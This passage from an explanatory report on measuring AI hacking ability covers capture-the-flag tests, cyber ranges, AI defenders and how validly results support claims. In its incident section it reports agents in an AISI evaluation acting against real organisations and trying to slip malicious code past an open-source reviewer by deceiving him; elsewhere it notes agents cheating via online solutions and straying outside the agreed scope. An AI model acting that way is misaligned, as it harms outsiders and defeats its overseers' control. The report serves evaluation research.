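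For the tests, the researchers selected 50 challenges from the unpublished library of Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11 of them with at most 30 commands per challenge. The table gives the success rate for each group of skills. The counts are inferred from the percentages and add up to the published total.

| Skill | Success rate | Probable count |
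|---|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Developing malware | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Gathering information | 11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% | 1 of 16 |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that evaluators pay too little attention to evasion and to the early stage of gathering information. The results fit the point about evasion well, but support for the other point comes mainly from records of real misuse, since the model apparently solved only one information-gathering challenge.

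The framework may overlook stages of an attack that only a much better model could make cheaper, because records of misuse show what attackers tried with the models they had. The researchers plan to keep updating their set of attacks, which should help. Success rates are also hard to convert into savings. The paper reports success rates and includes a chart of potential cost reductions, but it does not measure how much money or time an attacker would save.

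The agent must recover a flag in all 50 challenges, so they are still exam-style. The framework gives evaluators a better reason to choose one exam-style task over another, but it does not test whether an agent can decide for itself which stage to work on.

### What evaluators give up for realism

The most realistic targets are the hardest to reuse, because their owners repair the flaws that agents find. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running every model in the comparison at the same time, as Irregular did with its snapshot of FrontierCyber, but a model released a year later will still face a different test.

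Keeping a test secret protects it from training-data leakage but makes it harder for outsiders to find its faults. Koyalwar could find the faulty Argus challenges because he had access to them and to the run logs. Similar faults in a private benchmark might go unnoticed for years. The problem is greater for the classified testing process that, Axios reported, US agencies were due to establish by August 2026. Evaluators can let independent reviewers examine a private test, or publish its tasks after they stop using them. They can also publish their own mistakes, as AISI did with the router in Zero Energy.

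Harder tests take longer to build, and models improve in the meantime. Constantin reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, then tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it in four days in November. Models' time horizons for cyber tasks are also estimated to double around every five months. If that pace holds, a range designed to be twice as hard as today's models can manage will roughly match the models available when it opens, and will be too easy soon afterwards.

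Evaluators could design tests well beyond current models' abilities, but every model might fail at first, and the test would provide no information until one succeeded. Milestones that mark partial progress would help, though they are difficult to write for a network with no planted attack route. Evaluators could also make an existing network harder by adding an opponent.

### Tests with an active defender

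Most tests, including The Last Ones and Zero Energy, have no active defender, and AgentCyberRange has one in only a few of its networks.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared AI attackers on the same networks with and without an AI defender. Some networks came from MHBench, an open-source collection of simulated networks, and each session on these lasted an hour. Others came from private exercises run by a company that supplies ranges to governments and armed forces.

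The researchers tried three kinds of defence on MHBench: one agent at a bottleneck in the network, a separate agent on every machine, and a single agent with full control of all the machines. The table shows the results with the most effective of these on MHBench, and with a defender running Claude Opus 4.6 on the private exercises.

| Network | Attacker alone | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
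| MHBench, 6 hosts | All flags | No flags |
| MHBench, 30 hosts | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 hosts | No hosts |
| Company network | 11 of 13 hosts | 45% fewer hosts, about a third as fast |

The paper reports that defenders cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% appears to be a share of the 11 hosts that the attacker took when the network had no defender. A 45% reduction would leave about six hosts, which is 55% of those 11 but only 46% of the network's 13.

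These defenders had considerable advantages, because they had legitimate control of the machines and worked on them from the start of the attack. On MHBench, Opus 4.6 finished its first round of hardening in 4 to 15 minutes. If a defender repairs the planted flaws before the attacker reaches them, the attacker's failure shows that the repairs were quick but doesn't show that the defender could detect or outwit an intruder. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also measured success by counting captured flags or hosts, which does not show whether the network remained usable. Usability matters because a real company that changed every machine in 15 minutes would risk disrupting its own work.

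An earlier experiment by an overlapping group of researchers, reported in *Cybersecurity AI*, shows that whether defence looks easier than attack depends on how successful defence is defined. Pairs of AI teams played 23 matches in which each team attacked the other's machine and defended its own. Of the 46 teams, 54% repaired at least one flaw and 28% broke into the opposing machine, so defence looked easier. But only 24% repaired a flaw and kept their services fully available, and only 15% did both without being broken into. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28%.

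The choice of defender can also change the attacker's score. On the company network, a smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the intruder ten times as fast as Opus 4.6 did. But it failed to replace the login details and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 hosts, the same number as with no defender. An attack score means little unless the evaluators specify the defender's model, its permissions and how much warning it had.

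Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will resist saturation because better models improve both sides. This is plausible, but it makes progress harder to measure. If attackers win half the time this year and next, both sides may have improved greatly or neither may have improved at all. Testing each new attacker against the same old defender would show whether attackers had improved, but that defender would eventually become too easy to beat. Evaluators could use both an old and an up-to-date defender to measure attackers' improvement and their success against current defenses, at roughly twice the cost.

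None of these experiments used human defenders. People may respond more slowly than an AI agent, but they know their network and can phone a colleague to ask whether an unusual login is genuine.

### When a realistic test affects real people

Realism can also put outsiders at risk. The 19 out-of-scope actions that AISI discovered in July 2026 occurred while it was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, but some used it to act against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published that August.

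AISI had run seven models 122 times in total, and the actions occurred in ten of those runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are a poor estimate of how often each model would behave this way elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and some later agents built on what an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

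In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the person reviewing it, who refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It could not establish when the agent understood it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed everything was part of the test.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran. Such monitoring might have caught the problem sooner.

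AISI identifies several causes for the agents going out of scope. The agents pursued their goal persistently, and nobody had told them to leave the outside world alone. The task was also hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. The mistake was only part of the explanation, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

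AISI's technical report suggests that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier partly agreed, but said that "there's no way to do this universally" because models do not understand enough of the context. He still considers such testing essential.

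Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises them to limit an agent's permissions, use login details that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work around 1 October, after tightening controls on internet access, introducing live monitoring and reassessing its test design. The pause had a downside, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during it. AI companies also reported incidents in 2026 in which agents went beyond the intended limits of a test.

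Agents had no internet access on Zero Energy, which made the test less like a real attack, where an intruder can look things up and download tools. A model that fails the test might succeed with a search engine. But the restriction also prevents an agent from finding a published solution online, a form of cheating that Kouremetis observed, which makes a success more convincing.

AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route, partly because near-impossible tasks seem to push models towards breaking the rules. These checks are harder to apply to open-ended tests, because a test with no planted route has no intended solution to check and may be impossible. Such a test needs stronger containment than an exam-style task. The agent should also be able to stop and report that it found nothing without this counting as misconduct or a technical fault.

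### What each type of test offers

The table compares published examples. Its costs are not complete budgets, because evaluators seldom publish what they spend on staff.

| Type of test and example | What it can show | What it omits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short exam-style tasks, such as AISI's self-contained tasks | Whether a model has a particular skill, and how it compares with other models | Choosing a target, and deciding that there is no way in | About $10 per run on average at a limit of 50 million tokens |
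| Range with a planted route, such as The Last Ones | Whether an agent can combine many steps | Active defenders, and doubt about whether a route exists | Building and resetting a network, plus about 20 hours of an expert's time for one human comparison |
| Hardened range with no planted route, such as Zero Energy | Whether an agent can find a way in that the builders did not plan | Active defenders, and a clear meaning for failure | Five months to build, and a median of $168 per successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra |
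| Current real products, such as those in FrontierCyber | Whether an agent can attack software and devices that people use | Most of the surrounding organisation, and a clear meaning for failure | Reporting new flaws to the makers, and replacing targets as the makers repair them |
| Live network, such as the university's | How many valid weaknesses an agent reports, and how many of its reports are wrong | Exact repeatability, and a complete list of the flaws | Expert checking of every report, close supervision, and $2,000 for each professional in the comparison |
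| Range with an AI defender, such as the MHBench experiments | How an attacker copes with an opponent that changes the network | Human defenders, and the need to keep a business running | Running a second agent or more, and repeating the test because both sides vary |

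## What a result allows an evaluator to claim

A score of 45 captured flags out of 54 measures how well an agent did on those 54 tasks. Readers usually want to know something else, such as whether the agent could break into their company or replace its security testers. Exams for people raise the same problem, and psychologists have developed ways to check whether a score supports such a conclusion.

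### Construct validity

A construct is the attribute that a test's designers want to measure, such as skill at penetration testing. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises two major threats to construct validity named by the psychologist Samuel Messick. Construct under-representation means that the test leaves out part of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something other than the construct.

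An exam-style hacking task leaves out part of security work because the agent never has to decide whether there is a way in. The score may also depend on things other than hacking ability, such as whether the model remembers a published solution or refuses to try.

Evaluators can sometimes use data they already have to correct a score for irrelevant influences. Kouremetis did this by excluding the passes that involved cheating. But if a CTF never required the agent to choose a target, correcting the score won't show how well the agent chooses targets, and evaluators need a different test to measure that.

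Messick (1990) wrote in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none". It also depends on how people interpret the scores, so *How do I develop a psychological test or questionnaire?* warns against speaking of "the validity of the test" without qualification. For example, a CTF could be a good measure of whether a model can exploit a faulty login page but a poor measure of whether it could assess a hospital's network.

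*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) proposes setting out the claim as an argument and evaluating each inference in it. *Validation of educational assessments* describes four such inferences, any of which may be unjustified. The table applies them to a CTF.

| Step | What the evaluator infers | How the inference could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The agent submitted the flag, so it carried out the attack | The flag was available without an attack |
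| Generalisation | The agent would do about as well on similar puzzles | The model had seen the solutions to these ones |
| Extrapolation | The agent would do about as well on real systems | Real systems may have defenders, or no usable flaw |
| Decision | The developer should add a certain safeguard | The safeguard would not stop the attacks in question |

GPT-6 Astra's results show why evaluators need separate evidence before claiming that a model's ability generalises. The model scored perfectly on ExploitBench but did much worse on the version with recent flaws, and noze reports that it scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder benchmark.

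*A contemporary approach to validity arguments* advises evaluators to focus on the most questionable assumptions. For exam-style hacking tests, that is usually extrapolation. Evaluators can check scoring by reading logs and generalisation by adding new tasks, but extrapolation requires evidence from outside the test.

Many AI benchmarks come with little evidence of validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half had a contested definition of what they measured, or none, and nearly half offered no justification or evidence that they measured it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A benchmark may be valid even if nobody has published evidence for it, so *The Benchmark Trap* goes too far in concluding that many are "largely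 useless". *Measuring what Matters* covered articles from 2018 to 2024, so it missed most current hacking tests.

Evaluators can also check whether scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities but not with scores on tests of different ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 AI benchmarks. If open-ended security work requires different abilities from those CTFs test, models' scores on FrontierCyber and Zero Energy should correlate more closely with each other than with their CTF scores. This check would need results from many models on both tests.

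Averaging more CTF benchmarks tends to cancel out random errors, but it does not remove a gap that all the benchmarks share. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluators need to apply formal models from measurement theory to their results.

### From exam to job

A vendor whose agent passes a certification-style exam may conclude that the agent can do a penetration tester's job. The full argument is:

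1. The model passed the exam under stated conditions.
2. The exam's tasks represent the skills it names.
3. In people, those skills come with the other abilities the job requires.
4. The same is true of models.
5. Therefore, the model can do the job.

The first premise is the easiest to check if the evaluator publishes the test conditions and reads the logs for shortcuts. But a pass may not mean the same thing for an agent as for a person. For example, OSCP candidates can't use mass vulnerability scanners, whereas an agent may have been given a scanner or allowed several attempts at the same machines.

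For the second premise, *Establishing the Validity of Licensing Examination Scores* calls for evidence that an exam's questions are a suitable sample of the questions it could contain. OffSec's syllabus helps because it defines what the exam may cover. Many AI benchmarks have a weaker basis. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that 27% of those in the review relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever tasks are easy to obtain. A set of old competition puzzles may have the same problem. The premise is plausible for skill at exploiting familiar weaknesses, but much less so for security assessment as a whole.

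The third premise is a reasonable generalisation about people, but the UK's CHECK scheme no longer relies on it for team leaders, who must provide separate evidence of their experience and ethics.

The fourth premise is the weakest. In people, these abilities tend to go together partly because the same experience produces them. Someone who spends years learning to break into servers also learns to follow instructions, deal with colleagues and notice when a system is about to crash. A developer can instead train a model on many puzzles that software marks automatically. This may raise its exam scores without much improving its judgement about when to give up or what to leave alone, which is harder to mark.

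Evidence about human candidates therefore may not apply to models. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* gives the example that evidence supporting an exam's use to judge whether medical students are competent enough to pass a paediatrics placement does not justify using it to license paediatric residents. A language model differs from a human candidate far more than a resident differs from a student.

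Test results also suggest that models' skills are uneven. On Irregular's atomic challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% both at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% at evasion (avoiding detection). That was barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though Astra did much better than Sol on FrontierCyber. The evasion tasks may include some especially hard ones, but an evaluator who inferred Astra's skill at evasion from its skill at exploitation would have greatly overestimated it.

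A technically skilled agent may not behave well either. The agent that Yu and colleagues ran on its own made more valid findings than the average person, but it repeatedly tested systems outside the agreed scope. Most employers would assume that a certified tester can keep to a list of permitted systems.

Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of Irregular's suites and on Zero Energy, an open-ended test. A defender of the fourth premise could cite this as evidence that models which do better on exam-style tasks also tend to do better on open-ended ones. It is evidence that the abilities are related, but it supports using exam-style scores to rank models more than using them to predict what each model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's network attacks and 85% on its vulnerability tasks, yet it never broke into Zero Energy. Astra scored only 6 and 15 points higher on those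 exam-style tasks, and it broke into Zero Energy in every completed run.

Evaluators could test the fourth premise by giving many models both kinds of test. If exam-style scores predicted open-ended results well, even for models with unusual training, evaluators could often use the cheaper exam alone. Until someone shows this, they need direct evidence of open-ended ability, which removes the need to infer it from an exam.

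A model that fails an exam may still have useful or dangerous skills. On the university network, ARTEMIS missed a weakness that most of the professionals found, but it got into an old server that they had given up on.

### What a failure shows

A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because the cause may be a small budget or weak elicitation.

In April 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges. Its performance on The Last Ones was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected a larger budget to help further. The model could not complete the industrial range Cooling Tower, but *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version did so about a month later. The later result does not prove that the April version could have completed the range, but an evaluator who had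 declared in April that Mythos could not attack industrial networks would soon have had to reconsider.

News reports sometimes present uncertainty about whether a model can do something as a finding that it can't. AISI had not tested Mythos Preview on a hardened network, and wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model would be able to attack well-defended systems. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported AISI as finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". The article could have falsely reassured a company with a hardened network.

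A model may be capable of serious attacks even if its release causes no disaster. The research organisation Epoch AI describes an argument from people who thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's abilities. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weak evidence about what GPT-5.5 could do, because safeguards may have blocked attackers or attackers may have been slow to adopt the model.

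A failure is more informative when evaluators have ruled out explanations other than the model's inability. They can raise the budget until further increases stop helping, try several scaffolds, and confirm that someone else can succeed in the same set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy meets the last condition, because the Astra models later got into the network. The failure is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was weaker than the Astra models under AISI's conditions, but not that it could never succeed.

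A claim that AI systems can't do something also needs a date and the names of the models tested. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues concluded from AgentCyberRange that "current systems remain far from reliable end-to-end attackers". They had good evidence for this in the six systems they tested, which missed hidden parts of applications and gave very different results from run to run. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy in every run. The tests differ, so this result does not refute the June conclusion, but a reader in December should not apply that conclusion to the newest models.

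### Published wordings compared

AISI's statement about Mythos Preview is a good example of a limited claim. AISI wrote that success on one range indicates that the model is "at least capable" of autonomously attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has gained access to the network. "At least" allows for the possibility that better elicitation might reveal more capability. The systems described match the range, and the condition about access makes clear that the model did not have to get in from outside. The main weakness is that the statement generalizes from one network to a class of systems, and AISI signals this generalization only with the word "indicates".

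Thesis9 reports that AISI said the Zero Energy results should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a fair warning that better elicitation might reveal more ability, but readers could take "floor" to mean the least that the models would achieve anywhere. The models might do worse with safeguards on or against a security team. AISI is clearer in its own summary, where it says that the models could compromise "a more secure network without human help" by routes that nobody had intentionally placed there.

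Because of the router mistake, the results gave weaker support to AISI's claim that the models could carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the subject of a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reports these results:

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
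|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Working exploits that could run any code, on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. From this, the two institutes concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems "when directed to do so and given initial network access". AISI had used almost the same words for Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten attempts. "Capable of" can describe an agent that succeeds once in ten attempts or every time, so evaluators should report the success rate with the claim. With one success in ten, Kimi K3's true rate could be from under 1% to about 45%.

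The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone. They gave this estimate a wider confidence interval than their estimates for other models.

Much of this caution was missing from the headlines. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gave Kimi K3 an "overall score" of 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for top US models, but CAISI gives 32% as the model's score on one benchmark, ExploitBench. That score evidently includes credit for partial progress, since none of the model's exploits reached the benchmark's final stage. Readers might wrongly assume that about a third of its attacks worked.

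Park (2026), in *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, treated the same assessment as cause for alarm because anyone would soon be able to download the model. According to the article's subheading, the model has "no safeguards against offensive use", but the institutes had found only that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting such work in their tests.

Shen stressed how Kimi K3 compared with its rivals, and Park stressed what it could do. Both are legitimate subjects, but a small business with a poorly defended network should care more about what the model can do, because Kimi K3 can still be a threat to it even if another model would break in more often.

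Companies that sell hacking agents have a commercial reason to make broader claims. SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026) reports that the start-up Tenzai entered its agent on six CTF platforms. Tenzai's chief executive, Pavel Gurvich, said the agent outperformed roughly 99% of participants, or "more than 125,000 human experts".

The first half of that claim reports a ranking, and the second half assumes that everyone in the ranking is an expert. If 100,000 of the participants were beginners who solved a puzzle or two, the agent could beat 80% of the field without beating any experts. Tenzai said that solutions to some of the challenges were restricted, which makes leakage less likely for those, but solutions to the others may have leaked.

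Gurvich also said that AI can already bring "elite offensive capabilities to organizations on demand". This claim infers job performance from exam performance but omits most of the premises needed to connect them. SecurityBrief UK itself notes that CTFs do not always correspond well to conditions at companies with old systems, unusual software and strict operating rules.

### Rewriting an overbroad claim

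The claim "The model is as good as a certified penetration tester" omits the scaffold, the budget and the date. It also doesn't specify whether "as good as" means passing the same exam, finding as many flaws or being safe to employ. The table gives narrower claims that different kinds of evidence would support. The first uses invented figures, and the other two use published results from AISI and from Lin and colleagues.

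| Evidence | A claim it would support |
|---|---|
| A pass on an exam-style test | In November 2026, the agent reached the pass mark in 8 of 10 attempts on six practice machines modelled on a certification exam. Each attempt had a limit of 24 hours and $200. The agent had no human help, and every machine had a known way in. |
| Success on a range with no planted route | In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of one small, hardened network in 12 of 12 runs. It had its cyber safeguards off and could reach internal services from the start, but had no login details. Nobody responded to alerts. |
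| Validated findings on a live system | In ten hours on one university network, ARTEMIS with several models submitted 11 reports, of which nine were valid. It scored higher than nine of ten professionals under the study's scoring system. Nobody knows how many weaknesses it missed. |

The third claim comes closest to the original sentence, but it still concerns one run on one network. To justify that sentence, an evaluator would need to compare the agent with certified testers on many systems, including some with no serious flaws. Experts would have to check the findings without knowing who made them, and the evaluator would have to record any damage and any actions outside the agreed scope.

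The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* examines a test of how well surgical staff set up an operating robot. It concludes that the evidence supports using the test for trainee feedback, but not yet for accreditation. Similarly, the ARTEMIS result might justify adding an agent to a supervised team of testers, but not replacing the team.

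These versions are too long for a headline. Evaluators who shorten them should keep the qualifications most likely to change a reader's decision. For Zero Energy, the headline could be "AI breaks into hardened test network from the inside, with no one defending it", which leaves out little that a company would need to know at first.

### Warning early without overstating the evidence

Careful wording may delay a warning people need. Realistic tests take months to build, testing models against human defenders would take even longer, and attackers do not have to wait for the results. Readers may also mistake a list of limitations for reassurance, as the report on Mythos Preview shows.

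People can take precautions before they are sure of the facts. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into a company's network, and that an attack would cost the company $20 million. A $1 million precaution that would prevent the attack is worth taking, because it avoids an expected loss of $4 million. It would be worth taking at any probability above 5%. The evaluator can therefore recommend the precaution and report the probability as 20%, without claiming that the model can probably break in.

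OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it restricted internal work with GPT-6 Astra before confirming the model's rating. It claimed only that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time".

A warning can also be both urgent and exact. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, posted that the models "blew through" the institute's toughest tests, and AISI set out the limits of the test in its published results. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed, which is alarming enough without exaggeration.

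Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* argues that the social consequences of using a score are part of its validity. If silence about a result would be dangerous, that is a good reason to publish early and put the warning first, but it does not justify wording the result more strongly than the test supports.

The objection is still partly right about vague caution. A developer could say that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability in almost any new model, and people who hear this too often may stop listening. The warning is more useful if the developer also says which result raised the concern and which test could settle it. This also makes a precaution easier to lift. If later tests had shown that Astra fell short of Critical, OpenAI could have eased its restrictions without retracting anything it had said in August.
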